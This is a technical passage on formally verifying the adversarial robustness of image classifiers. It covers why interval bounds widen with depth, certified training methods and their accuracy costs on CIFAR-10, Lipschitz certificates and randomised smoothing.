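When all of a unit's inputs have intervals of the same width, IBP's rule for affine layers multiplies that width by the sum of the unit's absolute weights. A 3×3 kernel over 64 channels has 576 weights. If their mean absolute value is 0.02, their absolute values add up to 11.52, so one layer makes every interval about 11.5 times as wide. Ten such layers multiply the width by 11.52¹⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁰.

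A ball of radius 8/255 gives each pixel value an interval of width 0.063. If each layer multiplied that width by about 11.5, it would reach about 2.6 billion after ten layers. Verification would fail because that width is far larger than any realistic margin between the class scores.

The calculation assumes that no ReLU cuts off the part of an interval below zero. De Palma, Durand and colleagues use the same rule as a quick upper estimate of IBP's widths, and it is exact when that assumption holds. If every interval were centred on zero, each ReLU would halve the width, and the growth over ten layers would fall to about 4 × 10⁷, still far too large for verification.

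Actual changes to an image do not grow like this. Suppose that the 576 inputs to a unit all change by the same amount, with random signs, and that the weights follow a bell curve with the same mean absolute value of 0.02. Most of the changes cancel, and the weighted sum typically changes by only about 0.6 times as much as each input. An attacker who chooses the signs can change one unit's sum much more. But another unit with the same inputs may reach its worst value only when those inputs change in the opposite direction, so no single image pushes every unit in a layer to its worst value. IBP computes its bounds at every layer as if one could.

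For the adversarially trained CNN-7, De Palma, Durand and colleagues measured the effect by computing the cross-entropy loss from IBP's worst-case scores. The loss averaged about 980,000, compared with 2.3 for a network that gives all ten classes equal scores. A loss this large is nearly equal to the biggest lead a wrong class could have, so IBP could not rule out that a wrong class was ahead by nearly a million points. For a CNN-7 trained on IBP bounds, the average loss was 1.92.

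Stronger attacks during training tighten the bounds. The loss was 1.7 million with five PGD steps instead of ten, but only 26,000 with ten steps at 24/255, even though the perturbation ball was three times as wide. IBP still verified no images for any of these networks.

CROWN and its successors avoid much of this growth by tracking how units depend on the pixels, but their bounds also get looser as intervals widen. The triangle that encloses an unstable ReLU with input between l and u has an area of ½ × |l| × u, so doubling both l and u quadruples the area. Loose bounds in early layers therefore widen the intervals in later ones, which makes more ReLUs unstable and their triangles bigger.

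Tighter bounds on the hidden units would help, but a layer with 64 channels at full CIFAR-10 resolution has 32 × 32 × 64 = 65,536 units, and each needs a lower and an upper bound. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, note that computing these bounds can easily become the bottleneck. Verifiers therefore typically used a fast method for the hidden units and a slower one only for the final output.

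### Unstable ReLUs and the number of cases

Branch and bound can tighten loose bounds by splitting on unstable ReLUs, but each additional unstable ReLU can double the number of cases. If 1% of the ReLUs in that 65,536-unit layer are unstable, about 655 ReLUs may need splitting. Even 100 unstable ReLUs allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. A computer checking a million combinations per second would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ years to check them all.

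A verifier rarely has to check every case, because a positive lower bound on one case also proves all the subcases it would be split into. How early this happens depends on how tight the bounds are. If the true minimum in a case is 0.5 and the computed bound is 0.3 too low, the bound is still positive at 0.2 and the case is finished. If the bound is 3 too low, it is -2.5, and the verifier has to split again, perhaps many times.

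A benchmark in the 2026 competition isolates this effect. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable ReLUs. A simple case shows how that can make a proof harder. Take a ReLU whose input z always lies between 1 and 3. It is stable, and its output is exactly z. The expression

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs have inputs between −1 and 1, so both are unstable. Replacing the first with a lower line of slope 1/2 and the second with its upper line gives

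2 + ½(z − 2) − ½(3 − z) = z − 0.5.

The function is unchanged, yet the lower bound has dropped by 0.5.

The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks, some of them CIFAR-10 classifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 120 instances, proving 96 and finding counterexamples to the other 24. SuperSimple, which computes bounds without splitting, also found the 24 counterexamples but completed only 28 of the 96 proofs. Rewriting a network does not change its robustness, so a low verified share can reflect how a network computes its answers as well as which answers it gives.

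### Depth, width and normalisation

Intervals grow from layer to layer, and the growth compounds with depth. De Palma, Durand and colleagues compared PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, with CNN-7 and a five-layer version of it. Before training, PreActResNet18's IBP loss was more than 10¹⁰ times that of either shallower network.

Widening a layer adds terms to each sum. With 128 channels instead of 64 and the same mean weight, the growth factor per layer doubles to 23. Wider networks usually have smaller weights, which offsets part of this increase. If the weights shrink by a factor of √2 when the number of inputs doubles, the growth per layer still rises by √2, or 32-fold over ten layers. In the competition's networks, widening CNN-7 more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255. It made almost no difference at 8/255, probably because training for the larger radius has to keep the bounds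 so tight that extra width matters little.

Batch normalisation, which most deep image classifiers use, creates no unstable units of its own, but it can widen the intervals a verifier computes. During training it rescales each channel using the mean and spread of the current batch of images. Afterwards it uses fixed numbers and computes γ(z − μ)/σ + β, which is only a multiplication and an addition, so a verifier can merge it into the convolution before it. This multiplies the convolution's weights by γ/σ. If that ratio were 2 in each of ten layers, the intervals would end up 1,024 times as wide.

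Layer normalisation, common in transformers, is harder to verify. It computes the mean and spread afresh from each image, so the verifier has to bound a division in which the numerator and the denominator both vary. The competition's vision transformer benchmark uses batch normalisation instead, and its two CIFAR-10 networks are tiny, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. At a perturbation radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN still proved only 123 of the 200 instances that remained after images that were easy to decide were filtered out.

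Some tools cannot process such networks. Bright, the seventh-placed verifier, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. Another benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers that reduce values inside the network to −1 or 1, so a tiny change in a unit's input can flip its output. Only three of the thirteen tools decided any of its 45 instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, and no tool proved any instance.

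### Limits of interval arithmetic

These measurements don't show whether some other network could classify the same images and be easy to verify. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) studied this question for IBP in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*.

A small example shows why the choice of network matters. Put three points on a line at −2, 0 and 2. The network's output should be positive at the outer points and negative at the middle one, and the answers should hold within a radius of 0.9. Two networks that do this are

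f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1,

g(x) = ReLU(x − 0.9) + ReLU(−x − 0.9) − 0.1.

Around the middle point, f equals |x| − 1 and never rises above −0.1, so f is robust there. IBP allows both ReLUs to reach 0.9 at once, so its upper bound is 0.8, which is too high to prove this. In g, both ReLUs are zero throughout the ball around the middle point, so IBP gives an upper bound of exactly −0.1 and proves that g is robust there. It also proves that g is robust at both outer points.

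Mirman and colleagues prove that this kind of redesign cannot always work. If the balls around neighbouring points may come arbitrarily close to each other, then for every ReLU network that classifies three such points, there is a valid robustness claim that IBP cannot prove. Their sharper result for networks with one hidden layer considers points 2 apart with alternating labels, and requires robustness within a radius α of at most 1. Some of these networks are robust on all the points, but IBP cannot prove it for any of them when there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine points when α is 0.5.

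Mirman and colleagues argue that their theorems help explain why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 lags far behind ordinary accuracy. The theorems establish that IBP has a limit, but they don't show that CIFAR-10 at 8/255 lies beyond it. Balls of that radius around training images of different classes are not close to touching. By Yang and colleagues' measurements, they would only meet at a radius of 0.106, and 8/255 is 30% of that. Earlier work that Mirman and colleagues cite also shows that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate a wide range of functions.

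### Limits of treating each ReLU separately

CROWN, α-CROWN and the linear program with triangles are all tighter than IBP, but each relaxes one ReLU at a time. With fixed bounds on the hidden units, none can give tighter bounds than the linear program that uses the full triangle for every ReLU. Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019.

Two ReLUs are enough to see the barrier. Let x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, and let

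h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂.

The sum h₁ + h₂ is at most 2, so the margin m is at least 0.5 and the network is robust. Both ReLUs have inputs between −2 and 2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both inputs are 1, and each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5. The linear program therefore allows h₁ + h₂ = 3 and returns a margin of −0.5. Changing the slopes cannot improve this bound, because each triangle is already the tightest convex shape around its ReLU.

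Later methods get past the barrier in two ways. One is to add constraints that involve several ReLUs together. In the example, the inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 holds for every input, and adding it gives the true minimum of 0.5. The cutting planes in α,β-CROWN are constraints of this type. The other way is to split the problem into cases. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 2, so that case is verified. If x₁ + x₂ is not negative, splitting again on the sign of x₁ − x₂ verifies the remaining two cases.

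### Is verification inherently slow?

Given enough time, a complete verifier can always determine whether a counterexample exists. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

Verification is considered hard because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. In the problem 3-SAT, each clause joins three true-or-false variables, some of them negated, and the task is to find values that make every clause true. If false is 0 and true is 1, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when the clause "a or b or not c" is false and 0 when it is true. For each variable x, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it detects inputs that are not truth values. An input that makes all these terms 0 solves the puzzle. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists could therefore solve any 3-SAT problem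 quickly.

One of the competition's benchmarks contains 100 networks built this way from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and a given set of networks may contain few of them.

Because verification is NP-complete, a fast general method exists only if P equals NP. That question is open, so NP-completeness does not prove that verification needs exponential time. Researchers could get a firmer lower limit by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Verification would then need it too, because the encoding produces a network not much larger than the formula. That argument no longer holds, because OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that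 the refutation came with a machine-checked proof in the language Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

The refutation does not immediately make verifiers faster, because translating a verification problem into 3-SAT can make it much larger. A method that takes less than exponential time in the size of the translated problem may still take exponential time in the size of the network.

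### Verified shares without certified training

De Palma wrote in February 2026 that verifiers fail to certify adversarially trained networks "in a reasonable time", but the abstract of *Veriphi*, which appeared in June, reports 94% certification for such a network on CIFAR-10. Most of this apparent conflict comes from the difference in perturbation radius.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested small, fully connected ReLU networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and have roughly 191,000 parameters. At each radius, they ran verification on 512 random test images using β-CROWN bounds, with a limit of 60 seconds per image. They adversarially trained one network with PGD at 8/255 but verified it only at much smaller radii.

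| ε | Steps on the 0 to 255 scale | Verified, ordinary training | Verified, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 82% | 94% |
| 0.002 | 0.51 | 55% | 90% |
| 0.004 | 1.02 | 13% | 80% |
| 0.006 | 1.53 | 1% | 67% |
| 0.008 | 2.04 | 0% | 58% |

The 94% applies at a radius of a quarter of one brightness step. Stored pixel values are whole numbers, so a ball of that radius, or of radius 0.002, contains no stored image except the original. Only the last row uses a radius comparable with the usual 2/255, and none is near 8/255, where IBP proved nothing for the adversarially trained CNN-7. The small network also has far fewer hidden units than the convolutional networks common in this field, so a verifier has fewer ReLUs to bound. The sample size matters least, since 512 images give an error of about two percentage points at 94% and four at 58%.

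The figures themselves are also doubtful. By the paper's definition, an image counts as verified only if the correct class provably scores highest. If the figures are right, the adversarially trained network classified at least 94% of its sample correctly. Deshmukh and colleagues do not report its clean accuracy, but 94% would be exceptionally high. The leading network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, and the adversarially trained CNN-7 has 77.07%. Perhaps the program checked only whether the network's answer stayed the same, not whether it was right.

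The MNIST results in the same study have a different problem. For the network with IBP training, the verified share rises from 18% at a radius of 0.01 to 78% at 0.08. The ball of radius 0.08 around an image contains the ball of radius 0.01, so a network that is robust on an image at the larger radius is also robust on it at the smaller one. Sampling error cannot explain a 60-point rise. The columns may describe different networks, since the released models include MNIST networks trained at several radii.

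Until someone resolves these questions, *Veriphi* is weak evidence against De Palma's statement. It makes it plausible that a small adversarially trained network can be proved robust at very small radii, but this is consistent with De Palma's remark, which is about standard benchmarks.

### Why MNIST is easier

Verifiers had much more success on MNIST from early on. In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 92.79% for an adversarially trained network at a radius of 0.1, more than three times 8/255. Handwritten digits tolerate larger changes in brightness, and they are easy enough to classify with a small network, which has fewer layers to widen the intervals and fewer ReLUs to split.

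Deshmukh and colleagues suggest another cause, the number of inputs, which is 784 on MNIST and 3,072 on CIFAR-10. They argue that the width of IBP's bounds grows in proportion to the product of the number of inputs, ε and the size of each layer's weights. But the number of inputs alone does not explain their results. Their IBP-trained network had its best result on MNIST at ε = 0.08, where the product of inputs and ε is about 63. On CIFAR-10 at 0.008, that product is only about 25, yet the verified share was 0%. The weights must account for the difference, because harder images require larger weights. Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the number of inputs from that of image complexity. They propose testing on FashionMNIST, which also has 784 inputs but more varied images than MNIST.

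### The largest networks verified so far

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The number of ReLUs that the permitted changes can make unstable matters more. The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances. Some of these instances allow every pixel to change, but others allow changes to just one. A single pixel reaches only 576 of the 3.2 million units in VGG16's first layer, so all the other units there keep a fixed value and need no bounds.

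The same caution applies to Deshmukh and colleagues' largest model, which has 105.8 million parameters and plans aircraft cargo loads. At a radius of 0.05, they report proofs for four of ten problems and counterexamples for the other six.

The competition's two residual networks for CIFAR-100 are closer to CIFAR-10, since that dataset has photographs of the same size, in 100 classes. The networks have 17 and 19 convolutional layers and up to 3.8 million parameters. The designers had removed every image that plain CROWN could prove. Of the 200 instances that remained, α,β-CROWN proved 127 and falsified 33 within 100 seconds each. Deep residual networks can therefore pass verification on small colour photographs, but the developers of these two had used CROWN's bounds during training.

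## What does training for verification gain, and what does it cost?

Verifiers can prove little about networks trained by ordinary or adversarial methods, because the bounds they compute for those networks are too loose. Certified training includes a verifier's bounds in the training loss, which makes the finished network easier to verify. On CIFAR-10, it raises certified accuracy from almost nothing to about 65% at a radius of 2/255, and to between 35% and 40% at 8/255. The main drawback is lower clean accuracy. At 8/255, the best of these networks misclassify more than 40% of unaltered images.

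### A bound in place of the loss

Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst image that an attack finds, and the true worst loss in the ball may be higher. Certified training reduces a number that is never below the true worst loss. For each wrong class i, a verifier computes a lower bound dᵢ on the correct class's lead over that class anywhere in the ball. Cross-entropy depends only on these leads and falls as they grow, so

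worst loss in the ball ≤ log(1 + Σ exp(−dᵢ)).

The right-hand side is the certified training loss. If this loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), every dᵢ must be positive, so the image is verified.

An attack on the earlier network, which has one input and margin 2·ReLU(x) − x + 0.5, might search the interval from −1 to 1 and stop early, at x = 0.25.

| | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attack stops | 0.75 | 0.39 |
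| True worst case | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| IBP's bound | −0.5 | 0.97 |

Training can lower the last figure without making the network more robust. If the weight on the skip connection falls from 1 to 0.4, the lowest margin stays at 0.5, but IBP's bound rises from −0.5 to 0.1 and the proof succeeds.

IBP training uses IBP's bounds for the dᵢ. Full-sized intervals would be too wide for an untrained network, so training starts with narrow ones. For 2/255, De Palma starts from weights that keep the intervals narrow, trains for one epoch on the ordinary loss, and then spends 80 of the 160 epochs raising the radius from zero to its target. CROWN-IBP, which is used for one of TriGuard's two columns, began as a variant of this training with tighter final bounds.

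### Why loose bounds often train better

Tighter bounds are closer to the true worst loss, but training on them does not reliably raise certified accuracy. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained CNN-7 with each leading method under one program. CROWN-IBP, which uses tighter bounds than IBP, reached a certified accuracy of 57.11% against IBP's 55.99% at 2/255, but only 32.59% against 35.28% at 8/255. Methods that rely on still tighter bounds have generally done worse than those built on IBP.

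The usual explanation, from Jovanović and colleagues, is that tighter bounds are harder to optimise because they can jump when the weights barely change. CROWN's rule for choosing slopes can cause such jumps. For example, the margin 2·ReLU(x) + 0.5, with x between −1 and u, is never below 0.5. If u is 0.99, the rule gives slope 0 and a lower bound of 0.5. If u is 1.01, it gives slope 1 and a lower bound of −1.5. IBP gives 0.5 in both cases. Training follows the gradient of the loss in small steps, and the gradient gives no useful direction at a jump.

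IBP's drawback is that its bounds are exact only under a severe restriction on the network's weights. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) showed this for networks without ReLUs in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. Suppose an input x between −1 and 1 feeds two hidden units, a = x and b = x. The output a − b is always 0, but IBP gives it a range of −2 to 2. For a + b, the same range is exact. In general, IBP is exact on a two-layer network without ReLUs only if all the routes from a given input to a given output have the same sign. For a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights to meet this condition, only 19 of the 100 signs of the inputs' overall effects on the outputs can be chosen freely.

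Training on IBP's loss pushes a network towards this condition. Mao, Müller and colleagues compared IBP's intervals with the best possible ones and found that IBP training made IBP's intervals nearly exact in ReLU networks too. A network under such constraints can represent fewer functions, so it loses accuracy.

### Mixing an attack with a bound

Since about 2022 the best methods have used IBP more sparingly. Let aᵢ be the correct class's lead over class i on the image that an attack finds, and dᵢ IBP's lower bound on that lead. Two of the most successful losses combine them with a weight α between 0 and 1. CC-IBP mixes the leads and then computes the loss:

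L = log(1 + Σ exp(−[(1 − α)aᵢ + αdᵢ])).

MTL-IBP computes two losses and mixes those:

L = (1 − α) log(1 + Σ exp(−aᵢ)) + α log(1 + Σ exp(−dᵢ)).

CC-IBP and MTL-IBP are both equivalent to adversarial training at α = 0 and to IBP training at α = 1. For values in between, neither loss is guaranteed to bound the true worst loss. In the one-input example, where the true worst loss is 0.47, α = 0.5 gives 0.63 for CC-IBP and 0.68 for MTL-IBP, while α = 0.01 gives about 0.39 for both. The final certificates are still valid, because a sound verifier's result doesn't depend on how the network was trained.

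The best α depends heavily on the radius. De Palma uses 0.01 for CC-IBP at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Even a weight of 0.01 has a large effect when the IBP loss is very high. The adversarially trained CNN-7 described earlier had an IBP loss of about 980,000, and one hundredth of that would still be far larger than any loss from an attack. A small α therefore keeps the intervals from growing extremely wide but otherwise constrains the network fairly little.

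Melis and colleagues tried eight values of α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, clean accuracy and attack accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first but then dropped sharply, presumably because the bounds had become too loose for branch and bound to tighten enough.

SABR, another method in this family, computes IBP's bounds over a small box around the attacked image instead of the whole ball. Starting from smaller intervals makes the errors in the bounds smaller, but training then ignores the rest of the ball.

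### Learning from a network that cannot be verified

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones. Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to transfer some of that accuracy to certified networks by distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). In both papers, the teacher is an adversarially trained CNN-7, and the student has the same architecture.

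De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds to CC-IBP a penalty that grows with the distance between the student's features (the values just before its last layer) and the teacher's features on the unaltered image. For the student, the penalty mixes the features under attack with IBP's bounds on them, using the same α.

AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, leaves the features alone and imitates the teacher's probabilities:

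L = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on x, student on x_adv) + α · (IBP loss).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. The student receives the attacked image x_adv but is trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the original x. Melis and colleagues point out that this gives the student a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 20%, the ideal lead of "cat" over "dog" is log(0.8/0.2), about 1.4, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the lead grows.

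### Results on CIFAR-10

All the networks in this table are CNN-7s, and all figures are percentages. The CC-IBP and CC-Dist figures are De Palma's averages over six runs, the AD-CERT figures come from Melis and colleagues, and the rest come from CTBench. EDAC is a stronger form of adversarial training.

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Attack, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Attack, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
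|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 |
| Adversarial (EDAC) | 89.18 | 72.42 | about 0 | 78.95 | 42.48 | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.28 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.77 | 32.59 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |
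| CC-IBP | 79.83 | 69.03 | 63.51 | 54.13 | 36.06 | 34.89 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

The attack is AutoAttack, except in CTBench's four rows for certified training, where it is PGD plus the verifier's search for counterexamples. "About 0" means that the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust, with 1,000 seconds for each. In a larger test, De Palma tried 500 images on two adversarially trained teachers. The verifier certified six images (1.2%) at 2/255 and none at 8/255.

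Small differences between the rows mean little, partly because the three groups used three different verifiers. De Palma also writes that, as in earlier work, the settings were tuned directly on the test images, which tends to inflate the results. At 2/255, CC-Dist's gain over CC-IBP is 0.92 points, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. At 8/255, the difference in certified accuracy is well within the noise, and only the one-point gain in clean accuracy stands out.

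AD-CERT may well be the better of the two distillation methods for certified accuracy, but probably by much less than five points. Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist in their own program at 2/255 and got a certified accuracy of 59.80%, 5.40 points below AD-CERT. De Palma reported 64.43% for CC-Dist, less than a point below AD-CERT. Melis and colleagues say that further tuning might narrow the gap, and that the main remaining difference from De Palma's set-up is the teacher. CC-Dist keeps more clean accuracy in both sets of experiments.

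The CNN-7 from the 2026 verification competition has a clean accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255. Both figures are higher than those of any certified network in the table.

### Where the accuracy goes

In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, CNN-7 classifies 91.27% of the test images correctly with ordinary training. Clean accuracy is lower with CC-Dist, partly because the network is trained to resist attacks and partly because it is trained to be verifiable.

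| | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.27% | 91.27% |
| Lost with PGD adversarial training | 2.60 points | 12.56 points |
| Lost in addition with CC-Dist | 7.08 points | 23.53 points |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% | 55.18% |

Training for verification lowers clean accuracy by about 2.7 times as much as adversarial training does at 2/255, and by about 1.9 times as much at 8/255. At 8/255, CC-Dist classifies about 2,350 fewer images in every 10,000 correctly than the adversarially trained network does, but its robustness can be proved on about 3,500.

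Training for verification lowers accuracy under attack much less. At 8/255, AD-CERT reaches 36.69%, slightly above PGD training's 35.93% and about six points below EDAC. De Palma and colleagues also found settings at large radii on CIFAR-10 in which networks trained with pure IBP withstood attacks better than networks trained against ten-step PGD. So at 8/255 a certified CNN-7 is roughly as accurate under attack as an adversarially trained one, but does much worse on everything else. The gap under attack widens again with larger networks, and the RobustBench leader keeps 73.71% at 8/255, about twice as much as the best certified network in the table.

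### Lipschitz certificates

Branch and bound can take minutes per image, which rules it out for a system that has to certify its answers as it gives them. A Lipschitz certificate needs only one run of the network. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting safe radius as

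radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L × 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

and p is the norm that measures the changes. For the ℓ∞ norm the divisor is 2L, because the top score can fall by L times the radius while a rival rises by the same amount. For the ℓ₂ norm it is √2 × L. If L is 1, the photograph of a cat with scores of 4.1 and 3.3 gets a radius of 0.4 in ℓ∞ and about 0.57 in ℓ₂.

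A small L is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each give an L of 1,024, which shrinks the cat's ℓ₂ radius to about 0.0006. Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of 1. In the ℓ₂ norm, for example, a layer can use an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without stretching it.

A certifier also needs a constant that is a true upper bound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, note that power iteration, a common way to estimate the constant, doesn't guarantee an upper bound. They compute a sound constant for each pair of classes in advance. To certify an answer at radius ε, their program checks that the top class's score exceeds each other class's score by more than ε times the constant for that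 pair.

In De Palma's comparison, the best Lipschitz-based result for ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10 comes from SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz design from 2022. At radius 8/255, its clean accuracy is 54.84% and its certified accuracy is 40.39%, four and a half points above AD-CERT's. De Palma therefore treats Lipschitz methods as the state of the art at that radius, and adds that extra generated training data improves them further. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is only 56.94%, about eight points below AD-CERT's.

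Most other work on Lipschitz networks uses the ℓ₂ norm. Among this work, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best clean and certified accuracies on CIFAR-10. It uses no convolutions and mixes neighbouring parts of the picture by shifting them, which preserves distances exactly. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it scales to between one and two billion parameters and improves certified accuracy by up to 8 points at an ℓ₂ radius of 1.

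A Lipschitz label gives a radius for each image instead of a verdict at a fixed radius, as a verifier does. Unlike the verifier's verdict, it also applies to whatever answer the network gave, right or wrong, as Brau and colleagues stress.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with a vote. It makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on all of them, and returns the most common answer. If the winning class gets a share p of the vote, with p above one half, the answer cannot change within an ℓ₂ radius of

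R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits Gaussian smoothing, and this radius, to Cohen and colleagues.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the network changes its answer across a flat border. If a share p of the noisy copies falls on the correct side, the image is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the border, and moving it to the border reduces that share to one half. With σ = 0.25, the level that *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.32, and 99% gives 0.58.

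The program estimates p from a sample and uses a lower limit that holds with a stated confidence. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 0.62. If all of 100,000 copies agree, R rises to 0.95. The remaining 0.1% is the chance of error for each image, so a test set of 10,000 could contain about ten false certificates. The certificate also covers only the vote, so there is no guarantee for the underlying network if someone deploys it alone to avoid the thousands of runs.

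| | Formal verification | Lipschitz certificate | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for one image | verified, falsified or unknown | a safe radius | a safe radius |
| Applies to | the network | the network | the vote over noisy copies |
| Chance of error, if the program is correct | none | none | chosen in advance |
| Work per image | up to minutes or hours | one run | thousands of runs |
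| Example of a label | "verified, ℓ∞, 8/255" | "radius 0.57, ℓ₂" | "radius 0.95, ℓ₂, 99.9% confidence" |

### Radii in different norms

A radius of 0.57 can't be compared directly with 8/255, or 0.031, because the first is an ℓ₂ distance and the second is a limit on the change to each value. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 8/255, the ℓ₂ distance is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. An ℓ₂ certificate therefore needs a radius of 1.74 to cover the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, and 0.43 to cover the ball of radius 2/255. An ℓ₂ radius of 0.5, which RobustBench uses, covers an ℓ∞ ball of only about 2.3/255. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing can't certify any image at 8/255 in this way, because its largest possible radius is 0.95.

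Converting in the other direction, from ℓ∞ to ℓ₂, is just as wasteful. The largest ℓ₂ ball inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 has radius 0.031, because an ℓ₂ perturbation can fall entirely on a single pixel value.

Certified accuracies under the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, are the most misleading. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 83.8% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ₁ radius of 0.5 and 75.7% at 3.0, measured on a small computer for embedded devices. Both are about twice SortNet's 40.39% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, but the two norms allow different attacks. An ℓ₁ radius of 3.0 lets an attacker change three pixel values from black to white, or all 3,072 by a quarter of a brightness step each. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows eight steps on every value at once, a total change of about 96, but not the three large changes, so neither result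 implies the other.

### Is the cost inherent?

Some of the accuracy lost in training for verification was clearly avoidable. At 2/255, MTL-IBP achieved 11 points higher clean accuracy and 8 points higher certified accuracy than IBP, on the same network and with the same kind of bound. IBP, the older method, had constrained the network too much. Mao and colleagues found that at small radii the best certified networks had the loosest IBP bounds, as long as branch and bound could compensate for the looseness.

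At 8/255, however, the same change of method raised clean accuracy by nearly 6 points but certified accuracy by only 0.13 points. Certified accuracy for ReLU networks has stayed near 35% through every refinement, and De Palma suspects that these networks have a fundamental limitation at large radii. SortNet reached 40.39%, so any such limit comes from the ReLU networks or the way researchers train them, not from the photographs.

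Limited network capacity may also explain some of the loss of clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues (2023) found that widening networks improved certified accuracy but deepening them did not, as one would expect if errors in the bounds compound from layer to layer. IBP training also switches units off, because a ReLU that always outputs zero has a perfectly tight bound and contributes nothing. CTBench's measurements on CIFAR-10 show that even the newer methods leave much of the network inactive at large radii, while adversarial training does not. When the task is easy for the network, very little clean accuracy is lost. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, MTL-IBP has a clean accuracy of 99.18%, compared with 99.50% for ordinary training, and a certified accuracy of 98.37%.

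In 2024 Zhang and Sun argued, more pessimistically, that overlap between the classes caps certified accuracy whatever the network or the training. To see how a cap can arise, suppose that cats are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on a line and dogs from 1 to 2. A classifier with its border at 1 makes no mistakes. But if every answer has to hold within a radius of 0.1, it fails for the animals between 0.9 and 1.1, which are a tenth of the total, and no other border does better. If the classes also overlap, so that some pictures could be either, the cap is lower still.

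The logic is sound, but researchers dispute whether CIFAR-10 resembles the example. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that it does not at the usual radii, because balls of radius 8/255 around training images of different classes are far from touching. A cap at 8/255 would have to come from images that lie between those in the dataset, and its size would depend on how the distribution of images in 3,072 dimensions is modeled from 60,000 examples. The best undefended classifier's 99.5% clean accuracy also suggests that few images could belong to either of two classes.

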